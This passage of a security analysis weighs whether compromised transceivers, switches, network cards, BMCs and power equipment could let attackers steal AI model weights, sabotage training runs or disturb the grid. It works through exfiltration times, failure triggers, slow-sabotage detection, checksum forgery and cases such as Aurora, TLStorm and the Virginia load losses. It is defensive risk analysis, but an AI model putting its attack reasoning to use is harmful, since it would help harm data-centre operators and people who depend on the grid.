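**Ethernet** is harder to assess. Many AI clusters use RoCE, a version that moves data directly between the memories of different machines, much as InfiniBand does. Ethernet separates customers with VLANs, which are also labels. MACsec can encrypt each link, but only if the equipment supports it and the operator turns it on. There is no good public count of how many operators do this on their back-end networks, so an outsider cannot tell whether a particular Ethernet cluster is encrypted.

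NVLink is NVIDIA's own connection between AI chips, mostly within a server or rack. At these distances it usually runs over copper, so there are usually no optical transceivers to compromise, but the switch chips that join the links could still be a risk. It is unclear from public documents how often operators encrypt NVLink traffic.

The best evidence on the chips themselves is indirect. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) list encryption between AI chips as something the chips need to provide. They caution that current commercial products vary and still fall short of what the standard requires. They also tell AI companies to approach chip vendors early, because hardware security features take years to develop.

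*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere, who ranked confidential computing as the fourth most important priority in AI security. Confidential computing uses protected areas of a chip to guard weights and code while they are in use. The high ranking suggests that most operators do not yet have it, although several of the paper's writers work for companies that sell AI security products or services. The paper does not show what any particular operator does today.

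So a transceiver on a back-end network may well carry readable data, contrary to Quinn's argument, but that network normally has no direct route to the internet. Links that leave the site offer a way out, but they are the most often encrypted. A thief would therefore do best with one compromised device on the back-end network and another on a link that leaves the site.

### From the module to the switch

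The officials' second fear, malware, matters for theft because a module that took over its switch could use the switch's much greater capabilities. When a technician plugs in a transceiver, the switch reads the module's memory to identify its model and supported speeds, then keeps reading it to monitor temperature and laser power. The switch's software should treat the contents of this memory only as data. If the software didn't check them properly, a malicious module might supply an entry that caused the switch to run malicious code.

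Quinn notes that attacking a switch from a transceiver would require an existing bug in the switch's software, and that nobody has documented such an attack. The attacker would also need a bug present in the particular switch being targeted, because operators buy switches from several companies. A transceiver that worked against one version of the software might fail after an update.

An attacker may have an easier way in if the operator updates module firmware with a program from the module's maker. A malicious program could attack the computer it runs on without exploiting a bug in how the switch reads modules. An operator that uses only the switch vendor's tools would avoid this.

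### The other devices

The table applies the four steps to each device, on the assumption that an attacker already controls it.

| Device | Sees readable data? | Can select? | Can store or re-encode? | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transceiver | Only on unencrypted links | Only with an altered DSP | A very small amount | None of its own |
| Switch | Yes, unless the data was encrypted before it arrived | Yes | Yes | Management network, or another compromised device |
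| Network card | Usually, and it may do the encrypting itself | Yes | Yes | Good on the front-end network, poor on the back-end |
| Edge router | Mostly encrypted traffic, unless it does the encrypting | Yes | Yes | Direct |
| BMC | Not in the traffic, but it can take over the server | Yes, through the server | Yes, through the server | Management network |

A **switch** is much better suited to theft than a transceiver. Most switches can copy traffic from one port to another, a feature engineers use to find faults. The computer beside the forwarding chip has its own memory and storage. It could not keep up with all the traffic, but it could have the forwarding chip send it a small selection. According to NVIDIA, an InfiniBand switch also has a separate connection to the management network. Stolen data could leave that way if the operator has not closed off that network well enough.

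A single back-end switch would probably carry only part of the model, because training spreads the weights over many chips. The link between storage and the servers may be a better target. When a cluster starts up and loads the weights, the whole model may cross the front-end network as a set of files. If the operator keeps those files encrypted until they arrive in the server, an attacker who intercepts them at a switch gets nothing useful.

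A **network card** is even closer to the data. It can copy data directly from the memory of a server or an AI chip, without involving the server's main processor. Many cards also encrypt data for the server, so the data is still readable when it reaches them. NVIDIA's guide allows for the possibility that an operator cannot trust a card, which could give a false identity number or pretend to be a switch. The software that runs the network refuses to configure two devices with the same number, and operators can give it a fixed list of what should be connected to each port. These measures make impersonation harder, but the card would still see the data that legitimately passes through it.

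An **edge router** already has a connection to the outside world, so a compromised one could send copies of packets to another address, which is close to what the FCC meant by "misroute". Traffic between customers and an AI company is normally encrypted before it reaches the router, so a thief could learn only who is communicating, when and how much. The thief could learn more if the router itself encrypts the traffic between sites, because it receives that data unencrypted. A compromised router could also forward data that another device had stolen.

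The **BMC** on a server board handles little valuable traffic, but it can restart the server, change its firmware and often load a different operating system. An attacker who gets past its login, as *Lights Out* described, can use these abilities to take over the server and search its disks or AI chip memory for weights. Confidential computing should limit the damage, but Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips relies on a secure area in the server's main processor. They would prefer the AI chip to shut out the rest of the server by itself.

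In many data centres, the switch, the network card and the BMC could each complete the first three steps on its own. Transceivers have had most of the recent attention, but they are the least capable devices in the table.

### How long a leak would take

Even with a way out, a thief needs enough time. The time in seconds is

*t* = 8 × *N* × *b* / *r*

where *N* is the number of weights, *b* is the number of bytes that each one takes up and *r* is the speed of the leak in bits per second. A model with one trillion weights at one byte each comes to a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The table compares it with some smaller targets. The sizes of the code and the conversations are only examples.

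| Target | Size | At 1 kbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 0.3 seconds | Instant | Instant | Instant |
| Research code | 5 megabytes | 11 hours | 40 seconds | 4 seconds | Instant |
| Customer conversations | 1 gigabyte | 93 days | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 8 seconds |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 254 years | 93 days | 9 days | 2.2 hours |

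A signal hidden in a laser's brightness might carry only 1 kbit/s, which is too slow to steal a large model. At 1 Mbit/s, roughly the top speed of a typical transceiver's management link, the theft would take three months even if the switch passed on every bit. At 1 Gbit/s, a common speed for a BMC's network port, it would take a few hours. Theft through a BMC usually depends less on the port's speed than on whether the management network connects to the outside and whether anyone monitors it.

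A thief could halve these times by storing each weight in half a byte, though this would reduce the model's quality somewhat. A thousand modules, each leaking a different part of the model at 1 kbit/s, would take 93 days instead of the 254 years needed by one. The thief would then have to reassemble the parts, and each extra module would increase the risk of discovery.

Slow theft is also harder during training because the weights change at every step. Someone who spent three months copying them would end up with pieces of many different versions. A finished model's weights stay the same while it serves customers, so a thief can resume copying after an interruption, but the model will be three months older by the time the copy is complete.

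A terabyte of model weights is little data by a data centre's standards. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear* reports that officials have discussed a ban that would cover only transceivers that run at 3.2 terabits per second. A link at that speed could carry all the weights in 2.5 seconds. The connections out of the building are much slower, but a busy one could still hide a theft. If a chatbot's average answer contains 4,000 characters at one byte each, the weights take up as much space as 250 million answers. A company that sends out a billion answers a day might not notice that much extra traffic if the thief spread it over a few weeks. On a management network that normally carries temperature readings, the same transfer would be obvious to anyone who looked. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues want a physical cap on how fast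 data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

Such a cap would not protect smaller targets such as code, because any speed slow enough to keep the code safe would be too slow for ordinary work. Thiergart and colleagues list research, software and the model's outputs among the assets to protect. A rival could use the outputs to train an imitation of the model.

Encryption keys are smaller still, and a stolen key can make the other steps unnecessary. Someone who has tapped the fibre outside the building may already have recorded the encrypted traffic, and a leaked 256-bit key could let them read a terabyte of it. Modern systems limit this by changing keys often, so the thief has to keep stealing them. A stolen password for the management network might be more useful, since it could work until someone changed it.

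Instead of leaking a key, a compromised chip might generate one that an attacker can guess, as Becker and colleagues' altered random number generator did. If a device used such keys to protect a link between two sites, the stolen data would leave along its normal route at full speed, with nothing unusual in the traffic. The FCC gave a similar reason for rejecting an industry proposal to restrict only components that can route or read users' data. It said an encryption chip may do neither, yet could contain hidden logic that lies dormant for years. To weaken the keys, someone would have to tamper with the component that generates them, which could be a server's processor, a network card or a switch that encrypts its own links, but not an ordinary transceiver.

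## Could networking equipment be used to disrupt AI computation?

Disruption is technically much easier than theft. A transceiver that switches off its laser breaks the link without reading, storing or sending any data. Encryption hides the data on a link but cannot keep the link running. The transceiver's microcontroller controls the laser, so the maker could cause a failure through firmware alone, without altering the American-made signal processor.

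Some analysts who reject the spying claim accept that sabotage is possible. Quinn considers disruption the only plausible harm of the three that officials named. Cignal AI's *FCC Ban on New Chinese Optical Modules* (2026) rejects all three, for much the same reasons that Quinn gives against spying, but those reasons do not rule out firmware that makes the module fail by itself.

### Why one link can hold up thousands of chips

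In most large training runs, the chips combine their corrections to the model at the end of every step, and none can start the next step until it has the result. Engineers call this synchronous training. If a broken link cuts off one chip, the others wait. The software then usually stops the job and restarts it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of the run, so any work done since the checkpoint is lost.

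*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports how long restarts take at Meta. The software has to find a replacement server, reconnect all the chips, load the checkpoint and complete an unusually slow first step. Reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips but about 200 seconds with 98,000. A full restart took up to 10 minutes at the larger scale. Meta had worked hard to get these times that low. By comparison, *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which reconnecting just 2,048 chips took 1,000 seconds.

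A slow link can be almost as disruptive as a failed one. Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *MCCL*, simulated 16 chips in two servers and cut one chip's link speed by 50% to 88%. With the usual fixed schedules for exchanging data, the whole group slowed to the pace of that link. Such "gray failures" often set off no alarm. Those caused by congestion last 72 minutes on average, and those caused by hardware faults can last much longer.

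Newer networks are less fragile. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) describes training clusters in which each network card connects to several parallel networks. When a faulty transceiver on one switch repeatedly dropped its four links, throughput fell by about 25% for a minute and then recovered fully. But if the transceiver in the network card itself fails, the card loses all its connections and the job cannot continue. A saboteur would therefore do more damage with transceivers in the network cards than with those in the switches.

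Meta addresses this by dividing the cluster into 10 to 20 groups that each hold a full copy of the model. When one group fails, the others keep training while it recovers. In a test with 98,000 chips, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to three. It works because accidents rarely hit every group at once, but a coordinated attack could.

### How often training already fails

| Training run | Chips | Interruptions | Source |
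|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3, 2024 | About 16,000 | 419 in 54 days, or one every 3 hours | Borrill |
| A later Meta run | About 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers, or roughly one every 2.6 hours | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Meta's largest scale | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | Salpekar and colleagues |

The Llama 3 figures come from a survey in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026). The 2.6-hour figure assumes eight chips per server. With a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute restart, only eight of every 18 minutes (44%) go to useful training. Meta raised this share to 80% by dividing the training system into groups.

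Networking causes few of these interruptions. In the 32,000-chip run, Salpekar and colleagues attributed 36 of 678 interruptions (5.3%) to switches and cables, and 155 to the chips' memory. Another 61 were time-outs in the communication software, some of which may have been network faults. Many failures have no obvious cause. Borrill reports that over three months ByteDance counted 38,236 failures with a clear error and 5,948 without one.

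### A shutdown of many devices at once

To shut down a data centre's network, an attacker would need control of the firmware or controller chip in a large number of transceivers, and a way to make them fail at about the same time. A transceiver has no outside connection, so the attacker can't send it a command directly. The failure would have to be triggered by something that reaches the transceiver in normal use.

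| Possible trigger | How the module would detect it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in use | Its own counter | Modules installed on different days would fail on different days |
| Unusual heat | Its temperature sensor | A cooling fault or a laboratory test could set it off early |
| A pattern in the traffic | An altered signal processor | Someone has to send the pattern over every link, and link encryption would scramble it |
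| A management command or update | Its connection to the switch | The attacker needs control of the switch, or staff who install the update |
| A radio signal | A hidden receiver | It needs a transmitter nearby, and the metal housing would weaken the signal |

According to Quinn, the heat trigger is the one that worries the FCC. The idea of a radio trigger comes from a 2021 post on the NANOG mailing list for network engineers. The writer guessed that a receiver able to disable a chip would cost less than five cents, but did not build one.

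A timer is the simplest option because it needs only firmware, but the attacker would have to choose the date years ahead, without knowing whether it would fall during a crisis. The other triggers offer more control over timing but need either extra hardware or access to the site. A switch is much easier to trigger than a transceiver because it is attached to the management network, and an intruder on that network could shut it down with an ordinary command.

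Tests before installation would probably miss a dormant trigger in the optical modules. Once it fired, the switches would record the loss of light on every affected link, and investigators would have thousands of identical failed modules to examine. The maker would be the obvious suspect, so it could probably carry out such an attack only once.

If unplugging the transceiver modules and plugging them back in got them working, the network might be running again within days. If their firmware had erased itself, staff would have to replace the modules. At two minutes per module, replacing 100,000 would take 3,333 hours of work, or more than eight days for 50 technicians working eight-hour shifts. A typical AI data centre has millions of transceivers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, though not all would come from one maker.

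The technicians would also need replacement modules to install. Spares and a mix of suppliers would help a single site, but an attack on many companies at once would exhaust the stocks. In Fierce Network's *Ban on data center transceiver imports would be ‘terrible,’ analysts say*, Counterpoint Research estimates that the American makers Coherent and Lumentum could not take over the volume of the two largest Chinese makers within 12 to 24 months. Taking over that continuing supply is a bigger task than replacing one set of modules, but the estimate suggests that some sites could be down for months.

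Repairs may become harder if operators adopt co-packaged optics, which put the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (2026) explains that staff cannot replace these parts separately. It also reports that co-packaged links at Meta ran about five times as long between failures as links with plug-in modules.

### A slow rise in faults

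A maker could instead write firmware that makes a few more modules fail each week. This needs no trigger, and each failure would look like an ordinary defect. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 modules, each of which fails on average once in 5 million hours, and that failures are independent. The average time between failures anywhere in the building is

*T* = *M* / *n* = 5,000,000 / 100,000 = 50 hours

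where *M* is the average time to failure of one module and *n* is the number of modules. That makes about 175 failures a year. If the firmware doubled the failure rate, there would be one every 25 hours, or about 350 a year.

The 5 million hours is an assumption, and published figures vary widely. Borrill reproduces an industry slide based on an assumed 10 million hours between permanent failures of a module, but only 300,000 hours between "flaps", when a link drops out and comes back. With 100,000 modules, that would mean a permanent failure every 100 hours and a flap every three hours. Borrill also reports that 0.057% of Alibaba's links between network cards and switches fail each month, or one failure per link in about 1.3 million hours.

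An operator that keeps good records would notice a doubling of the failure rate, but not immediately. Failures would rise from the normal 3.4 a week to 6.7. At the normal rate, about one week in 18 would have seven or more failures by chance, so one such week would be weak evidence of a change. Over 30 days, the operator would expect 14 failures and see about 29, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 months.

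A rise in the failure rate could result from sabotage or simply from a bad batch of lasers. *First Demonstration of Multi-Agent LLM System for Million-Scale Optical Link Management* (2026), written partly by Huawei researchers, describes software that monitors several million transceivers for unusual readings, predicts which links will fail and draws on inspection reports for returned modules. But each module reports its own temperature and laser power, and the maker's firmware could falsify these readings. A consultant quoted in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* (Schuman, 2026) lists manipulated diagnostics among the risks. If the operator returns failed modules to the maker for inspection, the company under suspicion will be the one inspecting them. Comparing failure rates across suppliers, or sending some modules to an independent laboratory, would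 be more informative.

Sabotage mild enough to pass as a bad batch would also do little damage. If each of the 175 extra failures forced a 10-minute restart, the operator would lose 29 hours a year, or 0.3% of its training time, plus any work done since the last checkpoint before each failure. At Meta's largest scale, where something fails every 18 minutes, one extra failure every 50 hours would increase interruptions by about 0.6%. To double the number of interruptions, the attacker would have to make modules fail about 170 times as often as normal, and the operator would soon stop buying them.

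An attacker could do more harm by slowing links. A module that garbled a small share of its data would force the network to resend it, and one such link could delay a large job for hours. Operators may not investigate closely, because link faults are common. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) simulated ten flaps (brief link outages) a minute in a network of 64,000 nodes, a worst case based on real clusters, and *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking* calls repairing such flaps between switches a very low priority.

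Better measurement makes this kind of sabotage harder. Ferrero and colleagues built software that times every transfer between chips, finds the slow path and routes more data around it. In simulated training runs with slow links, the software cut training time by a factor of up to five. Meta's monitoring looks for the chip that is delaying the others. Neither method relies on the module's own reports. Once staff find the faulty module, they can replace it quickly, and *UB-Mesh* (2025) gives an average repair time of 75 minutes for network failures.

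### Corrupted data

An attacker might prefer to let a training run continue with wrong numbers instead of stopping it. Networks detect accidental errors with a checksum, a number that the sender calculates from a packet's contents and the receiver recalculates. If the two differ, the receiver discards the packet. A 32-bit checksum misses only about one random error in 4.3 billion, so a transceiver that flipped bits at random would mostly slow the network down.

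To get wrong data past this check, the attacker has to change the packet and then recalculate the checksum, which is possible because the formula is public. A transceiver would need an altered signal processor that could do this at full speed. If the switches encrypt the link with MACsec, the receiving switch would still reject the altered packet, because the transceiver does not have the key.

A compromised switch or network card can corrupt data more easily, since it may handle the data after decryption. If the operator uses NVIDIA's SHARP, the switch adds up the chips' corrections. A compromised switch could send back a wrong total with a valid checksum, and the chips would have no other total to check it against.

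Accidental corruption of this kind already happens, mostly inside chips. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta blamed such corruption for six of the Llama 3 interruptions and that Google estimated it occurred every week or two during Gemini training. In Meta's 32,000-chip run, corrupted or invalid numbers caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. Investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million.

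Meta now looks for faulty servers by running identical training calculations on individual machines and comparing the results. This would not expose a malicious switch, because the test runs entirely within each server. To detect one, operators would need to repeat a calculation over different network paths, or compare the totals computed by the switch with sums computed by the chips.

Recovery depends on when the corruption began. If it started three weeks before anyone noticed, the operator would have to go back to a checkpoint at least three weeks old and repeat the work. But subtle, lasting damage is probably hard to cause, because large errors stand out and later training may correct small random ones. To cause such damage, the attacker would need to know which numbers were passing through the device and how changing them would affect the finished model.

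### Services that answer users

Inference, the work of answering users' requests with a finished model, is less fragile than synchronous training. Ding, Pradeep and Singh (2026) note in *OMRC* that one inference job may exchange data among hundreds of chips, but an operator normally runs many separate copies of the model. If 100,000 chips run 500 copies on 200 chips each, a broken link disables at most one copy, or 0.2% of capacity, whereas the same fault could stop a synchronous training run on all 100,000 chips. The service can send new requests to the other copies and retry the ones that failed, so a user might notice only a short delay.

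A slow link similarly affects only the copy of the model that uses it. Corrupted data could produce wrong answers, which users might not recognise as wrong. But the stored weights would remain intact, so the operator could restore the service by replacing the faulty device and reloading the weights.

A simultaneous shutdown is the exception, because it could disable every copy in the building. The operator would then have to redirect requests to other sites, which might not have enough free chips at busy times. If those sites used the same modules and the trigger reached them too, they could not take the requests either.

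## What could compromised power equipment do?

Cutting the power stops the AI chips, the network and the cooling together, but data centres prepare for power loss more thoroughly than for any other failure. If the grid fails, the UPS takes over within milliseconds, and generators start before its batteries run out. To cause an outage, an attacker therefore has to disable the backup too, or attack something between the backup and the servers.

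Large sites usually bring power to each rack along two separate paths, in case one fails. This works well against accidents, but if both paths use the same model of UPS, one malicious update could disable both.

The table assumes the attacker already controls each device's electronics. Apart from the five-year figure for large transformers, the repair times are rough estimates for a site that has found the cause and keeps some spares.

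| Device | What remote control could do | Worst damage | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Set the wrong voltage, stop the cooling fans, report false temperatures | Overheated windings | Hours to bypass the electronics; up to five years for a new large unit |
| Switchgear and relays | Cut the power, or fail to cut it during a short circuit | Fire, or a wrecked generator | Minutes to hours by hand; months for new switchgear |
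| UPS | Cut the output, or hide a dead battery | Burnt-out electronics | Minutes to bypass; days for a circuit board; months for a large unit |
| Battery management system | Disconnect the batteries, or allow overcharging | Fire | Hours to reset; months after a fire |
| Inverter | Stop supplying power, or supply it at the wrong voltage | Burnt-out electronics | Hours to reload firmware; weeks or months for a new unit |
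| Rack power unit | Switch off servers | Damaged servers | Minutes to days |

An attacker can also erase a device's firmware, so that it no longer starts and staff have to replace its circuit board. Hackers did this in December 2015, when they cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They opened breakers remotely, then overwrote the firmware of the devices that linked the substations to the control rooms. They also used a UPS's network connection to schedule its shutdown. Staff restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, but remote control took far longer to restore.

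### Transformers

The attachment that gives an attacker the most control over a transformer is the tap changer, a switch that alters how many turns of a winding are in use. The output voltage is

*V*₂ = *V*₁ × *N*₂ / *N*₁

where *V*₁ is the input voltage and *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of turns on the input and output windings. Tap changers on large transformers typically cover about 10% in either direction. An attacker could therefore make the voltage somewhat too high or too low, and the UPS would respond as it would to a fault on the grid, by switching to its batteries. The chips would keep running.

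Overheating could do more lasting harm. Many large transformers need fans or oil pumps at full load, and an attacker might stop these while the monitor reported a normal temperature. A common engineering rule is that the paper insulation around the windings ages twice as fast for every 6 °C of extra heat, so it ages faster by a factor of

2^(Δ*T* / 6)

where Δ*T* is the excess temperature in degrees Celsius. At 18 °C too hot, the factor is eight, and insulation that should have lasted 40 years would last five. Much greater heat would destroy it sooner, but large oil-filled transformers usually have a mechanical device that trips the breaker when gas or pressure builds up in the tank. It contains no software to alter.

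A destroyed transformer would take longer to replace than anything else in the table, because new high-power units have long lead times. A site with spare capacity could run on its other transformers in the meantime, and some builders buy second-hand. According to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, Crusoe Energy, which is building a 1.2-gigawatt campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, has refurbished transformers from closed power plants. If the attacker damaged only the monitor or the tap controller, staff could disconnect it and set the voltage by hand.

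### Switchgear and the Aurora test

A protective relay measures current and voltage and signals a breaker to open when it detects a fault. An attacker who controlled the relay could open the breaker, which would cut off the circuit until someone closed it again. If the breaker was on the grid side, the generators would start as they would in a grid outage.

Stopping the relay from working could be more dangerous. Nothing would happen until the next short circuit, which would burn until a breaker further up the line opened. Regular testing might reveal the problem first, unless the malicious firmware could detect a test.

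A relay can also close a breaker at the wrong moment. The voltage of alternating current rises and falls 60 times a second in North America, and a generator has to be in step with the grid before anyone connects the two. If the breaker closes when they are out of step, the voltage across it is

Δ*V* = 2*V* sin(*δ* / 2)

where *V* is the peak voltage of each side and *δ* is the angle between them. A generator cut off from the grid drifts out of step by *δ* = 360° × Δ*f* × *t*, where Δ*f* is the difference in frequency and *t* is the time in seconds. If it runs 1 hertz too fast, a third of a second is enough for a gap of 120°, and the voltage across the breaker is then 1.73 times *V*. When the breaker closes, a surge of current wrenches the heavy rotor back into step.

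In a March 2007 test called Aurora, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator. They used a relay to open and close its breaker repeatedly, out of step with the grid. The generator shook, threw off parts and began to smoke. Destroying it took about three minutes, including pauses to inspect the damage.

The test showed that commands alone can destroy heavy machinery. The researchers controlled the relay from the start, so the test did not show how an outsider would gain control of it. Operators can add a separate device that prevents a breaker from closing unless the power on both sides is synchronised, and an attacker would have to defeat that too.

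Backup generators at data centres are often about the size of the generator in the Aurora test. Most stand idle, disconnected from the grid, so the attack could work only while they were running alongside another power source, such as during some tests. A site that runs its own generators around the clock in parallel with the grid is more exposed. So is a site whose backup generators share one set of controls, because those generators have to run in step with each other.

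### UPS units and TLStorm

UPS designs differ in how much equipment depends on each unit. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the grid, describes the main types in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. A central UPS typically supports 2 to 5 megawatts, while some sites put a unit of 3 to 4 kilowatts in each rack. A third type replaces the batteries with a spinning flywheel that supplies power until a diesel engine starts.

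An attacker who switched off a central UPS could cut power to everything it supplies, and the generators would not help because their power also goes through the UPS. Staff can usually restore power by turning a bypass switch, which connects the servers directly to the grid or the generators. The servers would then run without the UPS's protection until staff repaired it.

Malicious firmware could instead disable backup power without causing an immediate outage. The UPS might report a full battery while leaving it uncharged. The servers would then lose power at the next grid failure, and investigators might blame old batteries. Operators can guard against this by regularly running the servers on battery power rather than relying on the UPS's self-test.

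In March 2022, the security firm Armis published three vulnerabilities, which it named TLStorm, in the Smart-UPS range from APC, a brand owned by the French company Schneider Electric. Many of these units connect to Schneider's cloud service over an encrypted internet connection. Two of the flaws were in the code that handled this connection, and they let an attacker take over a unit without anyone clicking on anything. The third was that many models did not check firmware updates for a proper digital signature, so a unit would accept an attacker's version as genuine.

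Armis researchers attacked a UPS in their laboratory. They overrode the software's safety limits and caused repeated surges of current until a capacitor reached about 150 °C and burst, which ruined the unit. The test showed that an attacker could physically damage a UPS over a network.

Armis did not show that a large central UPS could be destroyed in the same way. The Smart-UPS range consists mostly of small units for offices, server cupboards and single racks, and bigger models may have protective circuits that software cannot override. Armis also did not report that anyone had used the flaws in a real attack. Schneider released fixes, but owners had to install them. Three weeks later, US agencies warned that attackers were getting into internet-connected UPS units, often by using the default password.

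The TLStorm flaws were accidental and affected a Western manufacturer's products. A Chinese manufacturer could gain the same control over its own products without such flaws, by signing a malicious update itself.

### Batteries, inverters and rack power units

A battery management system measures the voltage and temperature of the cells and disconnects them if something goes wrong. An attacker could make it disconnect healthy batteries, which would cause an outage only if the grid or the UPS also failed. Fire is the greater concern, because an overcharged lithium-ion cell can heat up until it ignites the cells next to it.

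Falsifying the readings would not be enough to cause this, because the charger normally has its own voltage limit, and fuses and pressure vents work without software. An attacker would have the best chance if one company had written the firmware for both the charger and the management system. According to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, most of the large battery stores that serve data centres use lithium iron phosphate cells, which resist overheating better than the main alternative. China makes more than 98% of these cells, so a site that lost its batteries in a dispute with China might struggle to replace them.

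A battery fire can keep a data centre closed for a long time, whatever the cause. In September 2025, a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took 647 systems offline, some for weeks. The fire started accidentally while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries. Operators limit this danger by keeping large battery stores in separate containers outside.

Governments worry more about inverters' effect on the grid than on any one building. *Foreign Inverter Ban* (Martin, 2026) reports that a US government task force concluded that Chinese makers might be able to make inverters cut off solar power or feed in too much of it, which could damage equipment and possibly cause a local power cut. The official notice, the FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), also mentions data theft.

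Losing a nearby solar farm would matter little to a data centre on the grid, because other power stations would make up the difference. But an off-grid site that runs on solar panels and batteries depends on its inverters to set the voltage and frequency for everything else. If all the inverters shut down, the site would lose power unless it had generators that could take over.

Rack power units are the last step before the servers, so no UPS or generator can compensate for their failure. Many let staff switch individual outlets off and on remotely to restart a server that has stopped responding. An attacker could use the same feature to turn off every server in the building. Staff could fix that outage quickly by replacing the units with ones that have no network connection. In newer racks, power supplies convert the current for a whole rack of chips. An attacker who could use their firmware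 to raise the output voltage far enough might destroy chips worth much more than the power supply, although most designs include a circuit that cuts the output if the voltage gets too high.

### What happened in Virginia

Attackers could also use compromised power equipment in data centres to disturb the grid. Supply and demand on a grid must always match. When demand suddenly drops by a large amount, frequency and voltage rise, and if they rise too far, power stations and other equipment disconnect to avoid damage.

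Northern Virginia has the best-documented cases. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester (a device that protects against power surges) failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. The utility's equipment disconnected the line, then automatically tried to reconnect it several times in case the fault had cleared. In total, the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds. Each short circuit lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and reduced the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

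About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres. NERC found that the data centres' own equipment had switched them to backup power and that the utility had not disconnected any of them. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* puts the number of data centres at 60.

The data centres' settings explain why so many disconnected from the grid together and stayed off it. A battery UPS normally returns to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But many sites also counted the voltage dips, and if they detected three within a minute, they moved to backup power until someone switched them back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. Flywheel units typically need someone to switch them back too.

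The grid coped well. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and settled in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitor banks, which support the voltage when demand is high. NERC found that neither frequency nor voltage reached a dangerous level, which is hard to reconcile with the headline about narrowly avoided power cuts.

Larger losses have followed. The figures in the table come from NERC, from the utility Dominion Energy and from PJM, the company that runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states.

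| Date | Cause of the line fault | Demand lost | How long it stayed off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2024 | Failed lightning arrester | About 1,500 MW | Hours, for most of it |
| 17 February 2025 | Tree | 1,500 MW (PJM) or 1,800 MW (Dominion) | – |
| 19 June 2025 | Another fault on the February line | About 1,300 MW | 20 to 90 seconds |
| 22 July 2026 | Broken joint in the line | About 3,800 MW | Up to 30 minutes |

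The loss in June 2025 was brief because data centres had changed their settings after talks with Dominion, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Report on the Evaluation of Cybersecurity* (2025). Anyone who controlled the equipment's firmware could change the settings in the opposite direction, making the equipment more likely to disconnect and slower to return.

In July 2026, the first wave of disconnections triggered a second. PJM reports that 2,970 megawatts of demand disconnected after the fault, which raised the voltage, and that the high voltage then caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives a preliminary timeline with the two waves about a minute apart. Frequency reached 60.092 hertz. PJM lost nearly 4% of its total demand and rebalanced supply within nine minutes.

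None of these events was an attack, but they show that large numbers of data centres can disconnect from the grid without anyone planning it, partly because their equipment is so similar. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, blames standard designs that companies copied from one site to the next.

An attacker who controlled enough UPS units could cause a similar loss without a grid fault by ordering them all to switch to battery in the same second. If each unit supported 2 to 5 megawatts, 300 to 750 of them would match the loss of July 2024. The real events affected only data centres close enough to detect the voltage dip, but a malicious command could reach connected units all over the country. The attacker could also choose a moment when the grid was already under strain, or bring the demand back all at once, which NERC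 considers a danger in itself.

The FBI told a working group in Virginia that an adversary could use compromised data centres or cryptocurrency mines to cause outages, and that Chinese-made equipment was a particular concern. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's summary gives no example of such an attack. To cause an outage this way, a Chinese maker would need a large share of the UPS units in one region, and no Chinese company is among the five leading suppliers in North America. An outsider who found another flaw like TLStorm in a popular Western brand might reach more units.

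It is not clear how large a loss would cause a blackout. PJM's grid absorbed a loss of 3,800 megawatts with help from its neighbours, because it belongs to a network covering most of eastern North America. Texas has a smaller grid with few links to others. In a preliminary assessment, its operator, ERCOT (2026), used a limit of 3,200 megawatts for large users that might disconnect together.

The data centres themselves would barely be affected. In Virginia their chips kept running on backup power, and a site with a day or two of fuel could operate until the grid recovered. Nearby homes and hospitals would be worse off.

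Regulators have begun to set rules for how data centres respond to faults. In Texas, requirements to stay connected through brief voltage dips took effect on 1 August 2026. In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit national standards by the end of the year, and NERC expects more to follow in 2027 (FERC, 2026). The drafts in NERC's *Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) include one on coordinating protection settings, but Wharton says the first set will not require data centres to stay connected through a minimum voltage dip. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November.

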